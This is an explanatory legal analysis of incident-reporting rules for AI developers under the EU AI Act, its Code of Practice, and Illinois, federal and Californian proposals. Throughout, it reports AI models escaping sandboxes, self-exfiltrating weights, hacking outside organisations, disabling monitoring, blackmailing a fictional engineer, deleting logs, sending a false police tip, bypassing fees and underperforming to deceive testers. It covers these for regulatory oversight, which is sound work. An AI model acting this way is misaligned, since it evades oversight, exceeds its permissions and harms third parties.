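OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also offer AI models in the European Union, where the AI Act requires them to report serious incidents. The Act has nothing like California's evaluation exclusion, but its reporting requirement still leaves out most of what developers see in tests, because an event must cause harm to count as a serious incident. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applies to testing.

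### The Code and Article 55

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to the provider, normally the company that developed the model, of any general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk once training uses more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York, so it can cover models that the state laws do not. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that hundreds of models might exceed the EU threshold within a few years. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the text for only about 5 to 15 providers.

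Article 55 gives providers four duties. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; protect the model against theft and attack; and "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents. Reports must go to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay", but the article doesn't specify a number of days.

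The Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, present it as a guide to demonstrating compliance but state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Article 55 binds companies whether or not they sign the Code, and a company that doesn't sign has to show the AI Office that it complies by some other adequate means. Meta, which declined to sign in 2025, must still report serious incidents without undue delay but has not promised to meet the Code's deadlines.

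The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, not for breaking the Code as such. But a signatory that missed a deadline it had accepted would struggle to argue that it had reported without undue delay.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

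- a person dies or suffers serious harm to their health;
- critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption;
- there is a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

The definition mentions neither deception nor evaluations. A model that deceives its developer without causing any of these results has not caused a serious incident, whether the deception happens in a test or in public use. If the deception led to a death, the event would fit the definition even in an evaluation designed to elicit deception.

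The EU definition is narrower than SB 53's for deception, which California sometimes treats as reportable before anyone is hurt, but wider for most other events. If an escaped model erased a bank's records without injuring anyone, as in the earlier example, its developer would have to consider both whether the incident seriously harmed property and whether it disrupted critical infrastructure. The words "directly or indirectly" also make it harder for a developer to avoid reporting an incident by pointing to a later human mistake.

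The fundamental rights category is the hardest to apply. EU data protection law protects a fundamental right, so a model that broke into a database of personal records might fall into this category without injuring anyone or damaging anything. The wording does not require the breach to be serious, although it defines a "serious incident". According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the law is not entirely clear about how serious an event must be before it has to be reported.

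The words "AI system" raise a smaller problem. Article 55 binds the providers of models, and the Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is the usable product built around a model. The distinction should matter little for agents, because a model that testers have connected to tools and given a task is already part of something that looks like a system.

### What a signatory has to report, and when

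Commitment 9 of the Code covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". A signatory's deadline for a first report depends on the type of harm.

| Result of the incident | First report due within | In the Act's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration or self-exfiltration of model weights | 5 days | No |
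| Death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, even if it only suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model caused the harm. As in California and New York, the period does not start if the company fails to notice the incident. But the Code requires signatories to look for incidents, including in police and media reports, research papers and incident databases.

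The first report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. The company must also describe its response and any action it recommends to the authorities. It must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then file a final report within 60 days. By then it must also provide an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs that produced the model's behavior and any safety measure that failed or was bypassed.

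For an incident in a test, those inputs would include the testers' instructions, so the AI Office could see how far the testers had provoked the behavior. In California, the developer judges this itself and may decide on that basis not to file anything.

According to Samwald and colleagues, the reason to track relevant information before any serious incident occurs is that companies can lose evidence before they know they need it. They add that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Signatories must keep their incident records for at least five years.

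The row on cybersecurity breaches matters most for the events of 2026, and its legal status is uncertain. Self-exfiltration is when a model copies its own weights to a place outside its developer's control. Article 3(49) does not cover this, or cyberattacks in general, unless one of its listed harms follows.

One interpretation is that the Code adds a kind of reportable incident. It gives these breaches their own deadline. It also specifically mentions self-exfiltration, which would be odd if signatories had to report it only after someone died or a power grid failed. The Code's recitals also call for an interpretation focused on assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

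On the other interpretation, the row only sets a deadline for breaches that already meet the Act's definition of a "serious incident". This interpretation has the better legal basis, since a voluntary code cannot enlarge a statutory duty and Commitment 9 refers throughout to "serious incidents", the term the Act defines. The row would then cover fewer breaches, but it would still shorten some deadlines. For example, a report on an attack on a hospital that caused serious harm to patients would be due in five days instead of 15.

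A cautious signatory would report a serious breach within five days and dispute later whether it had to. If a model copied its own weights to an outside system, SB 53's weight theft category would not apply unless someone was injured or killed as a result.

### Where elicited behavior goes instead

The Code treats most test findings as evidence about risk. Every signatory must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Unlike the state laws, the Code explains what loss of control means, though only for risk assessment. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the Code lists deception as one possible source.

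The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, listed loss of control, automated AI research and large-scale discrimination as separate risks. The final text keeps loss of control and lists models that create or improve other models as a possible source of it. It dropped large-scale discrimination from the risks that every signatory must assess.

Signatories must actively look for these behaviors. The Code calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected behavior, and methods that make a model less likely to deceive its testers, for instance by deliberately performing badly. A signatory that follows the Code will run tests much like the one in which Claude Opus 4 threatened a fictional engineer.

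The results then go into the Model Report. For each relevant evaluation, the company must describe what the test involved, how it scored the model and how it elicited the behavior. It must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and any run that materially affects the understanding of the risk. The AI Office can ask for more. The company must also include available reports from outside evaluators.

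If a signatory ran Anthropic's blackmail test today as part of its loss-of-control assessment, it would have no serious incident to report, because nobody would have been harmed. But it would have to give the AI Office the results and some of the transcripts. California's Office of Emergency Services would receive less, because the state's transparency reports and internal-use summaries can describe test results in general terms.

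In the software repair example, a model disguises a command and deletes a log entry. The developer does not have to file an EU incident report, because nobody suffered a listed harm. The test's purpose does not affect this, though it could decide whether the developer must report in California. The deleted entry is still evidence about loss of control and belongs in the Model Report if it informs the developer's risk assessment.

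The main weakness of this route is that the Model Report is not due until the company places the model on the market. The AI Office could therefore have learned of Apollo Research's warning about an early version of Claude Opus 4 no sooner than the public did. A model that never reaches the market does not need a Model Report, and the Code has no equivalent of California's quarterly summaries of internal-use risk.

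The AI Office does receive some information earlier. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the computing threshold, or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends. The Code of Practice also requires each signatory to adopt a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. Where the framework divides a risk into tiers, the company must include an estimate of when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The AI Office might therefore know that a dangerous model is coming but not how it behaved in recent tests.

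After release, the company must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. A later test could provide those grounds. The public may see little of these reports, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

Employees are another possible source of information. The experts who led the Code's drafting recommended a dedicated channel where AI whistleblowers could communicate anonymously, and the AI Office opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025.

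### Near misses

The Code mentions near misses several times but never requires a separate report on one. However, a signatory must reassess its safety framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate. One example the Code gives is a near miss that is likely to show that a model's risks are unacceptable.

The near miss can involve a "similar" model, even one from another company. An escape at OpenAI could therefore require Anthropic to review its own framework, if Anthropic knew about it. The state laws have no such rule. The Code's rule works best when companies publish their near misses, but the Code does not require them to.

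Signatories must also consider near misses when they identify systemic risks, and a near miss can be a reason to update a Model Report. If a company changes its framework as a result, it must record how and why in a changelog and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. The AI Office could therefore learn of a sandbox escape that hurt nobody, but a company that decided its framework was still adequate would have no new version to send.

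Later reports on a serious incident must also include patterns from the company's monitoring that may be connected with it, such as data on near misses. The AI Office might therefore learn of earlier escapes after another one does serious damage.

### Whether the Act covers testing

Everything so far assumes that the Act applies while a developer is testing a model. More than a year before the Hugging Face intrusion, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Applicability of EU's AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* that companies and lawyers were unsure whether it does.

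Two paragraphs of Article 2 exclude research from the Act. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. This is unlikely to help a large AI company with its main models, which it builds to sell. The company might have a better argument for a model it intended only for research, but if it used that model to help build its next commercial one, it would have difficulty arguing that research was the model's sole purpose.

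Article 2(8) matters more for evaluations. It excludes research, testing and development on a model or system before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. It then adds: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion."

The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI's models did reach Hugging Face's real servers, but they got there because OpenAI's containment failed, and OpenAI had not planned to gather data there.

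The limit fits better when the developer chose to use real websites, as Anthropic did when it had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out tasks on random web pages. Even then, a lawyer could object that inventing tasks is not the model's intended purpose and that Anthropic was not checking compliance with the Act. Medical AI raises similar difficulties. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* lists simulated environments supplemented with live data among the ways a developer might get around the rules, and suggests that technical checks unrelated to a clinical purpose may still count as development.

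### The Commission's view of a model's lifecycle

Under the guidelines on model providers' duties that the Commission published in July 2025, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training in which the model learns from huge amounts of data. Any later development by the provider, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle. The Commission likewise told Soares (2026), as reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including loss of control, applies from the start of that run until the model is retired.

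Under the approach in the Commission's guidelines, a helpful-only version of a released model, meaning one with its safeguards removed, should not count as a new and unreleased model. A developer that tests such a version is still working on the same model, which is already on the market. The exclusion in Article 2(8) covers only activity before a model is placed on the market.

The guidelines do not bind the courts, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

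### The lawyers' dispute

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". In his view, lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping from tests. He also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer had put an escaped agent into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the interview.

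The Act's definitions support him. Placing a model on the market means making it available for the first time, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A company whose agent escapes has not supplied anything to anyone. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built on concepts such as "placing on the market". He added that experts have not settled how far the AI Office can act against a model that its developer is still testing.

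Parts of the Act also support the Commission. Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. Recital 114 says they should evaluate a model before it first reaches the market, and Recital 115 says they should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". These passages would make little sense if the Act did not apply at all before release.

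Scannell's side can reasonably answer that a rule requiring a company to evaluate a model before selling it is a condition of sale. Such a rule gives the regulator a reason to ask for the test results after release, but it does not by itself make the test a regulated activity. The recitals help to interpret the Act but cannot override Article 2(8).

An unnamed Commission official described less enforcement than the guidelines might suggest, telling Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes from testing and then affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

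This is a sensible policy, since it exempts contained tests and covers the ones that go wrong. But the official considers whether the model has affected the market, while the criterion in Article 2(8) is whether the company has placed it on the market. The virus comparison is a reason for somebody to regulate escapes, but it doesn't establish that the AI Act does, particularly as Article 2(8) requires testing to comply with other EU law, which may already provide remedies for a break-in.

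If the courts accepted the official's test, the Act could apply when an agent escaped its sandbox, but it would not apply to a blackmail scenario run within one until the model was released. This would change little for incident reports, because a contained test rarely causes harm.

The Article 2(8) exclusion looks strongest for a model that the company has never released in any form and weakest for one that it already sells. Whether it applies therefore depends on which model the developer was testing, as well as on whether the event happened in a test.

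### The 2026 events under EU rules

The research exemption is hard to apply to the Hugging Face intrusion because OpenAI was testing more than one model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, the exemption could not cover its part in the attack. But according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" (quoted in Andrš, 2026). *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models that companies never release publicly may still fall under the Act.

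Recital 97 bears on her argument. It would free a company from the duties for models that it uses purely internally, if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Even without that exception, an AI company that uses an internal model to develop its commercial products would have trouble calling that use inessential. OpenAI's best reply would be that it was testing the research model, not using it for its business.

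If the Act applied, OpenAI would still need to decide whether the intrusion was a serious incident. Nobody has reported a death, an injury or a disruption of critical infrastructure. But the agents gained access to five customer datasets, and if these held personal data about people in the EU, the intrusion may have involved a breach of data protection law. Hugging Face could also argue that the intrusion seriously harmed its property. A cyberattack on this scale would be a natural example of a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, although the row covering such breaches may not create a duty of its own.

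Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the intrusion reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is less sure that OpenAI had to report it. OpenAI did file a report with the EU. It publicly acknowledged its part in the intrusion on July 21, so a five-day limit would have expired by July 26 at the latest. According to California, OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion to the state.

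In May, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report, adding that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Soares says the Act required a report. That may be right, but it depends on the same two questions as the Hugging Face case, and an escape that reaches a website does not necessarily cause any of the listed harms.

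In Anthropic's case of the false police tip, the exclusion for testing before release should not apply, because the company was already selling Claude Haiku 4.5. The EU rules are also more likely than SB 53 to cover a smaller model like this one, because their computing threshold is lower. But the tip caused no serious harm to anyone, so Anthropic would not have had to report it as a serious incident.

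The exclusion in Article 2(8) also seems a poor fit for the case in which Claude Mythos 5, while helping a researcher with a statistics project, queried a state agency's database without paying. The exclusion covers research regarding AI models, and this researcher was only using one as a tool. Here again the harm was too small, because an unpaid fee is hardly a serious loss of property.

The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July and August are closer to the threshold, because Claude entered other organizations' systems. If they count as serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code, Anthropic had to report each one within five days of becoming aware of it. Google, which has also signed the Code, would have had the same deadline for the three companies that Gemini hacked. The victims' location may also matter. Article 55 does not limit incident reports to harm inside the EU, but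 it concerns systemic risks "at Union level", and a company could argue that this excludes a break-in affecting only Americans.

### The Commission's powers and its questions

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines in August 2026, days after the news of the Hugging Face intrusion, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* explains.

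The maximum EU fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. California can seek at most $1 million for a single unreported incident.

The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that these powers are sufficient but that the AI Office needs more resources, expertise and political backing. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out that market restrictions are limited because a provider can say it has shut down one model and is now using another. He suggested that regulators clarify what they might require instead, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem.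 Such an order would be far more useful than a sales ban for a model that a company uses only internally.

OpenAI could also argue that it should not be penalized for the intrusion at Hugging Face, because it took place in July, before the Commission could impose fines. The Commission could reply that the duties already existed, and that this argument does not cover any failure that continued after August 2, such as a report still missing in September.

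The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organizations. The AI Office had sent both companies requests for information after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

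Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed that day that the AI Office had sent such requests, without naming the companies. The questions concerned security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

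Unlike an incident report, these questions apply whether or not a company has had a serious incident, so they can reveal weak sandboxes and poor monitoring before anyone is harmed. The week before, the Act's Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office, had told Virkkunen that many incidents might be going unreported, according to the Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny. But the AI Office can hardly ask about an escape that nobody has mentioned.

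Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that on November 16 the AI Office updated the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, on its enforcement work and on recent incidents.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission wanted to know more about the break-ins and whether they had affected EU-based organizations. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies".

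Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might deal with the research exemption by treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This would rest on the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so the Commission would not have to prove that anyone suffered a harm listed in Article 3(49). It would still have to show that the Act applies to a model under test, and a fined company could challenge the penalty in the EU's courts. The courts might then settle whether the Act covers testing without deciding which test incidents a developer has to report.

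## Later laws and proposals that redraw the line

While European lawyers were still arguing over the AI Act, a new US law and three proposals addressed what developers should report. Illinois enacted a frontier AI law in July 2026, and two members of Congress introduced the federal FRONTIER Act later that month. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, and in November the state published recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered.

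Illinois copied SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. The FRONTIER Act, OpenAI's request and California's recommendations would add incidents in which nobody is hurt. The FRONTIER Act keeps the evaluation exclusion, but press accounts of the other two do not mention it.

| Text | Must a loss of control injure someone? | Evaluation exclusion | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Yes | Kept | 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
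| FRONTIER Act | No | Kept | 72 hours | Introduced, not enacted |
| OpenAI's request | No, but the conduct must threaten a third party's confidential information | Not mentioned in press accounts | None reported | Request only |
| California's recommendations | Probably not | Not mentioned in press accounts | 48 hours | Awaiting a bill |

### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the bill as modeled substantially on the California and New York laws.

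The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses almost the same wording for incident reports. It lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident and keeps both the harm conditions and the evaluation exclusion.

Illinois's wording is clearer than California's on one point. In California's sentence, the words about catastrophic risk come directly after the evaluation exclusion, so a lawyer could argue that they describe the evaluation and not the deception. Illinois put "and" before those words, which rules out that argument. The change does not resolve the dispute over whether the exclusion covers only tests of deception or any safety evaluation.

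Pritzker signed the law 15 days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, so the legislators could not have considered that case. The law would not have required a report even if it had been in force, for the same reasons that SB 53 did not.

Illinois took its 72-hour deadline from New York. The period begins when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The developer must report to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, who alone can sue over a missing report. In California, the report goes to an office that cannot bring such a case. Only large developers face penalties in Illinois, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

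The Illinois law may cover more tests of unreleased models than New York's, which applies only to models with some connection to New York. Illinois similarly limits its duty to register, but not its duty to report incidents. Read literally, the law would require a developer that tests a model entirely in California to report a qualifying incident to Illinois. The developer would probably argue that a state cannot demand reports about events that have no connection to it.

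From 2028, the Illinois law also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents and checks whether the company has met its duties on safety frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. A framework must describe how the company identifies critical safety incidents, so an auditor could ask how it decides what a test was "designed to elicit". In California, nobody outside the company has to examine that decision. However, the audit does not cover the part of the Illinois law that requires companies to report incidents, so an auditor who thought the company should have reported one might have no occasion to say so.

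### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. A longer discussion draft had come out about seven weeks earlier, so the bill was not simply a reaction to the disclosure. The bill gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the draft.

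The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's four categories but removes two of the harm conditions. It makes unauthorized access to a model's weights reportable even if nobody is hurt, and "loss of control of such model" reportable without any further condition. The catastrophic harm and deception categories keep California's conditions, including the evaluation exclusion.

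Removing the injury requirement for weights would affect tests as well as thefts. If OpenAI's models had reached a model's weights when they got into the company's own research infrastructure, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report even without an injury. The bill doesn't require the intruder to be a person, and it doesn't exclude evaluations from this category. A model that altered its own weights without permission could therefore cause a reportable incident even if testers had been trying to make it do so. The developer's best defense would be that the testers had authorized the attempt.

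The bill would also fill a gap in the states' 24-hour rule for imminent danger, which does not cover a model that has escaped but has not yet hurt or deceived anyone. Under the FRONTIER Act, the escape could be a critical safety incident. If the escape posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

Ordinary incident reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Each report would have to give the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The Under Secretary could require more information by regulation, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive copies of the reports.

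The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day counts as a separate violation. A report 30 days late could cost a developer $30 million. The penalty also applies to smaller frontier developers, which must report under the California and New York laws but are not fined under them.

Some elicited behavior would still reach the government through outside verifiers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed verification organization. The organization would have access to unredacted records, including those on internal use, and would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months. A test that elicited deception would fall under the exclusion, but the verifier could still describe it if it exposed a weakness in the company's safeguards.

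### Whether every sandbox escape would be reportable

Under one reading of the bill, a model that breaks out of its sandbox has by definition escaped its developer's control, so the developer would have to report every escape within 72 hours.

The definition's structure gives this reading some support. The drafters put an evaluation exclusion in the deception category but not in the loss-of-control category two lines earlier, and courts usually treat such a difference as deliberate. A developer could therefore not avoid reporting a loss of control merely because it happened in a test. The loss-of-control category also doesn't require the developer to have released the model.

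But the bill does not define loss of control, and experts use the phrase for very different events. Gruetzemacher's (2026) proposed plan for responding to such incidents uses the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which concerns systems operating outside anyone's control. A model that escapes a sandbox for ten seconds before an engineer stops it would not meet that definition, and would probably not meet the EU Code's either. Apollo Research distinguishes three grades, which it calls deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. A brief, harmless escape would be at the mild end of any such scale, and the bill does not set the level at which reporting begins.

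The evaluation exclusion is a reason not to read "loss of control" too broadly. Suppose testers stage a scenario to see whether a model will disable its monitor, and it does. The exclusion keeps this result out of the deception category. If disabling a monitor also counted as loss of control, the developer would have to report the test anyway, and the exclusion would achieve almost nothing. A court would probably avoid that outcome by requiring that a model do more than defeat a single safeguard.

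An escape and a loss of control can also occur separately. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos broke out of a closed environment because a researcher asked it to, so the researcher arguably lost control only when it took further steps. Mythos 5 did not escape from anything in the UK AI Security Institute's test, but its unauthorized actions against real organizations are better evidence of lost control than the requested breakout.

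The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July and August are harder to classify, because Anthropic had told Claude to carry out a cyberattack in what was supposed to be a simulation. Anthropic could argue that the containment failed but the model followed its instructions. The government could answer that a developer that doesn't know its model is attacking strangers is not controlling the model in any useful sense. The government's argument seems stronger to the extent that the reporting duty exists to warn officials about dangerous events, whoever is at fault.

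The Hugging Face intrusion would almost certainly qualify, because the models attacked a real company without OpenAI's knowledge. OpenAI acknowledged its part on July 21, so the 72-hour deadline would have expired by July 24 at the latest. OpenAI would also have had trouble denying that the category covers other cases, because, according to California's lawsuit, it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If OpenAI's use of that phrase matched the statute's, it would have owed the government more than 80 reports.

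In the software repair example, the developer would first have to decide whether the model's short, unauthorized connection to the internet was a loss of control. If it was, neither the purpose of the test nor the size of the risk would matter, though both can matter under SB 53. In the version where testers planted a reason to tamper with the log and the model stayed inside the sandbox, the exclusion would still apply and the developer would probably have nothing to report.

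The claim that every escape would be reportable is therefore too strong, though the bill would cover the escapes that caused the most concern in 2026. The daily penalties would also encourage cautious developers to report doubtful cases. Congress could settle which escapes must be reported by defining loss of control. The Under Secretary might not be able to, because the bill's list of permitted regulations includes report formats and coverage thresholds but not the definition of an incident.

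The bill has not become law. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, judged federal regulation unlikely because President Trump wanted to speed up AI development to compete with China. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses, and its supporters would have to introduce it again.

If the bill did pass, it would override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, according to the sponsors' summary. For test incidents, it would replace narrower state definitions with a wider one, although federal preemption often weakens state rules.

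### OpenAI's request to California

On August 21, a month after disclosing the intrusion, OpenAI asked California to change SB 53. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. The company wanted the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents.

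SB 53's incident definitions already apply before release, so extending the law to models under test would mainly add a duty to monitor them. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that OpenAI wanted the rules to go beyond reporting. Monitoring would address a gap, because the state deadlines start only when a developer notices an incident, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to notice some of theirs. A reporting duty would presumably follow from the monitoring duty, but press accounts of OpenAI's request describe only the monitoring.

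OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. The word "could" means that no harm has to occur, so an agent that found a way into another company's customer records but did not use it might qualify. In this respect, the definition is broader than SB 53's loss-of-control category.

In other respects it is very narrow. It describes the Hugging Face intrusion closely, because OpenAI's models got past another company's security and into five customer datasets. Few of the other known cases fit as well:

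- OpenAI's models compromised part of the company's own research infrastructure, and its agents could disable its internal monitoring. Neither event involved a third party's controls.
- An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and posted publicly on GitHub. Press accounts mention no confidential information.
- Claude sent a false tip to the police and filed visa forms through pages that were open to anyone, so it had no security controls to bypass.
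- Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. It got around a restriction, but data that an agency sells to the public is hardly confidential.

The definition also excludes damage that does not involve confidential information. It would not cover an agent that broke into a hospital's network and shut down its equipment with no prospect of reading any records, even though the agent bypassed security controls. It also would not cover a model that learned during training to deceive its developer, unless the deception threatened someone else's data.

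The request would therefore add to SB 53's existing categories without fixing them. The evaluation exclusion applies only to deception, so it would not affect a separate category for these intrusions if lawmakers created one. They would have to make this clear, since a developer might otherwise argue that a hacking test is designed to elicit the behavior in OpenAI's definition.

OpenAI asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, partly to stop models from getting around internal controls. These requirements would oblige a developer to build better safeguards, but not necessarily to tell the state when they failed.

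Some observers doubted OpenAI's motives. The company had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request might help prevent a catastrophe and also help OpenAI keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said that large companies may already have the systems and money to absorb the costs, while their competitors may not. OpenAI wrote that better security for training and evaluation had taken "substantial engineering work", caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and required meaningful amounts of computing power.

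How strong this suspicion is depends on whom the new duty would cover. If it applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the rivals affected would mostly be companies such as Google and Anthropic, which can afford it. If it applied to every frontier developer, a new company with little revenue could face the same monitoring costs as OpenAI. Lawmakers could limit this burden by exempting smaller companies from the monitoring or setting a simpler standard for them. Even if the proposal is self-interested, it could still be a good one, and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta suggest that OpenAI was not the only company that needed better monitoring.

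The narrow definition is a better reason for caution than the possible harm to competitors. It would have required OpenAI to disclose little more about the Hugging Face case, which was already public, and would not have required reports of most of the behavior that came to light afterwards.

### California's own review

Newsom signed an executive order on September 18, 2026, directing the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53 reports, to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws by November 16. Kuang reports that Newsom wanted to know how to extend the list of reportable incidents to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hacks. He also asked about outside safety evaluators, independent checks of companies' safety frameworks, and a "kill switch" for dangerous models. The kill switch had been part of SB 1047, which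 he vetoed in 2024.

The order's wording suggests that the injury requirement would be removed. None of the hacks that prompted the order is known to have injured anyone, so a definition that still required death or bodily injury would not cover them. The hacks also took place during tests, so a law that followed the order would have to cover at least some test incidents, including some in which the developer had told the model to hack.

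The state released its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. The Government Operations Agency prepared it in consultation with the emergency office and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the recommendation on incidents as "Expand safety incident reporting". Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days, according to a CalMatters article that the local news site Lost Coast Outpost republished as *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

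Neither summary gives a new definition of an incident or mentions the evaluation exclusion. The governor's announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It would be strange to justify wider reporting with these incidents and then exempt them because they happened in tests. The case for covering contained tests is much weaker. A scenario like Anthropic's blackmail test involves no escape and no outside platform, so California could cover every incident the governor cited and still exempt deception in staged tests, which would make its law much like the FRONTIER Act.

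A 48-hour deadline would be shorter than the 72 hours New York and Illinois allow. It would be easy to meet when a model has broken into another company's systems, because the basic facts are plain. For deception, how easy it would be to meet would depend largely on when the period began, as in New York.

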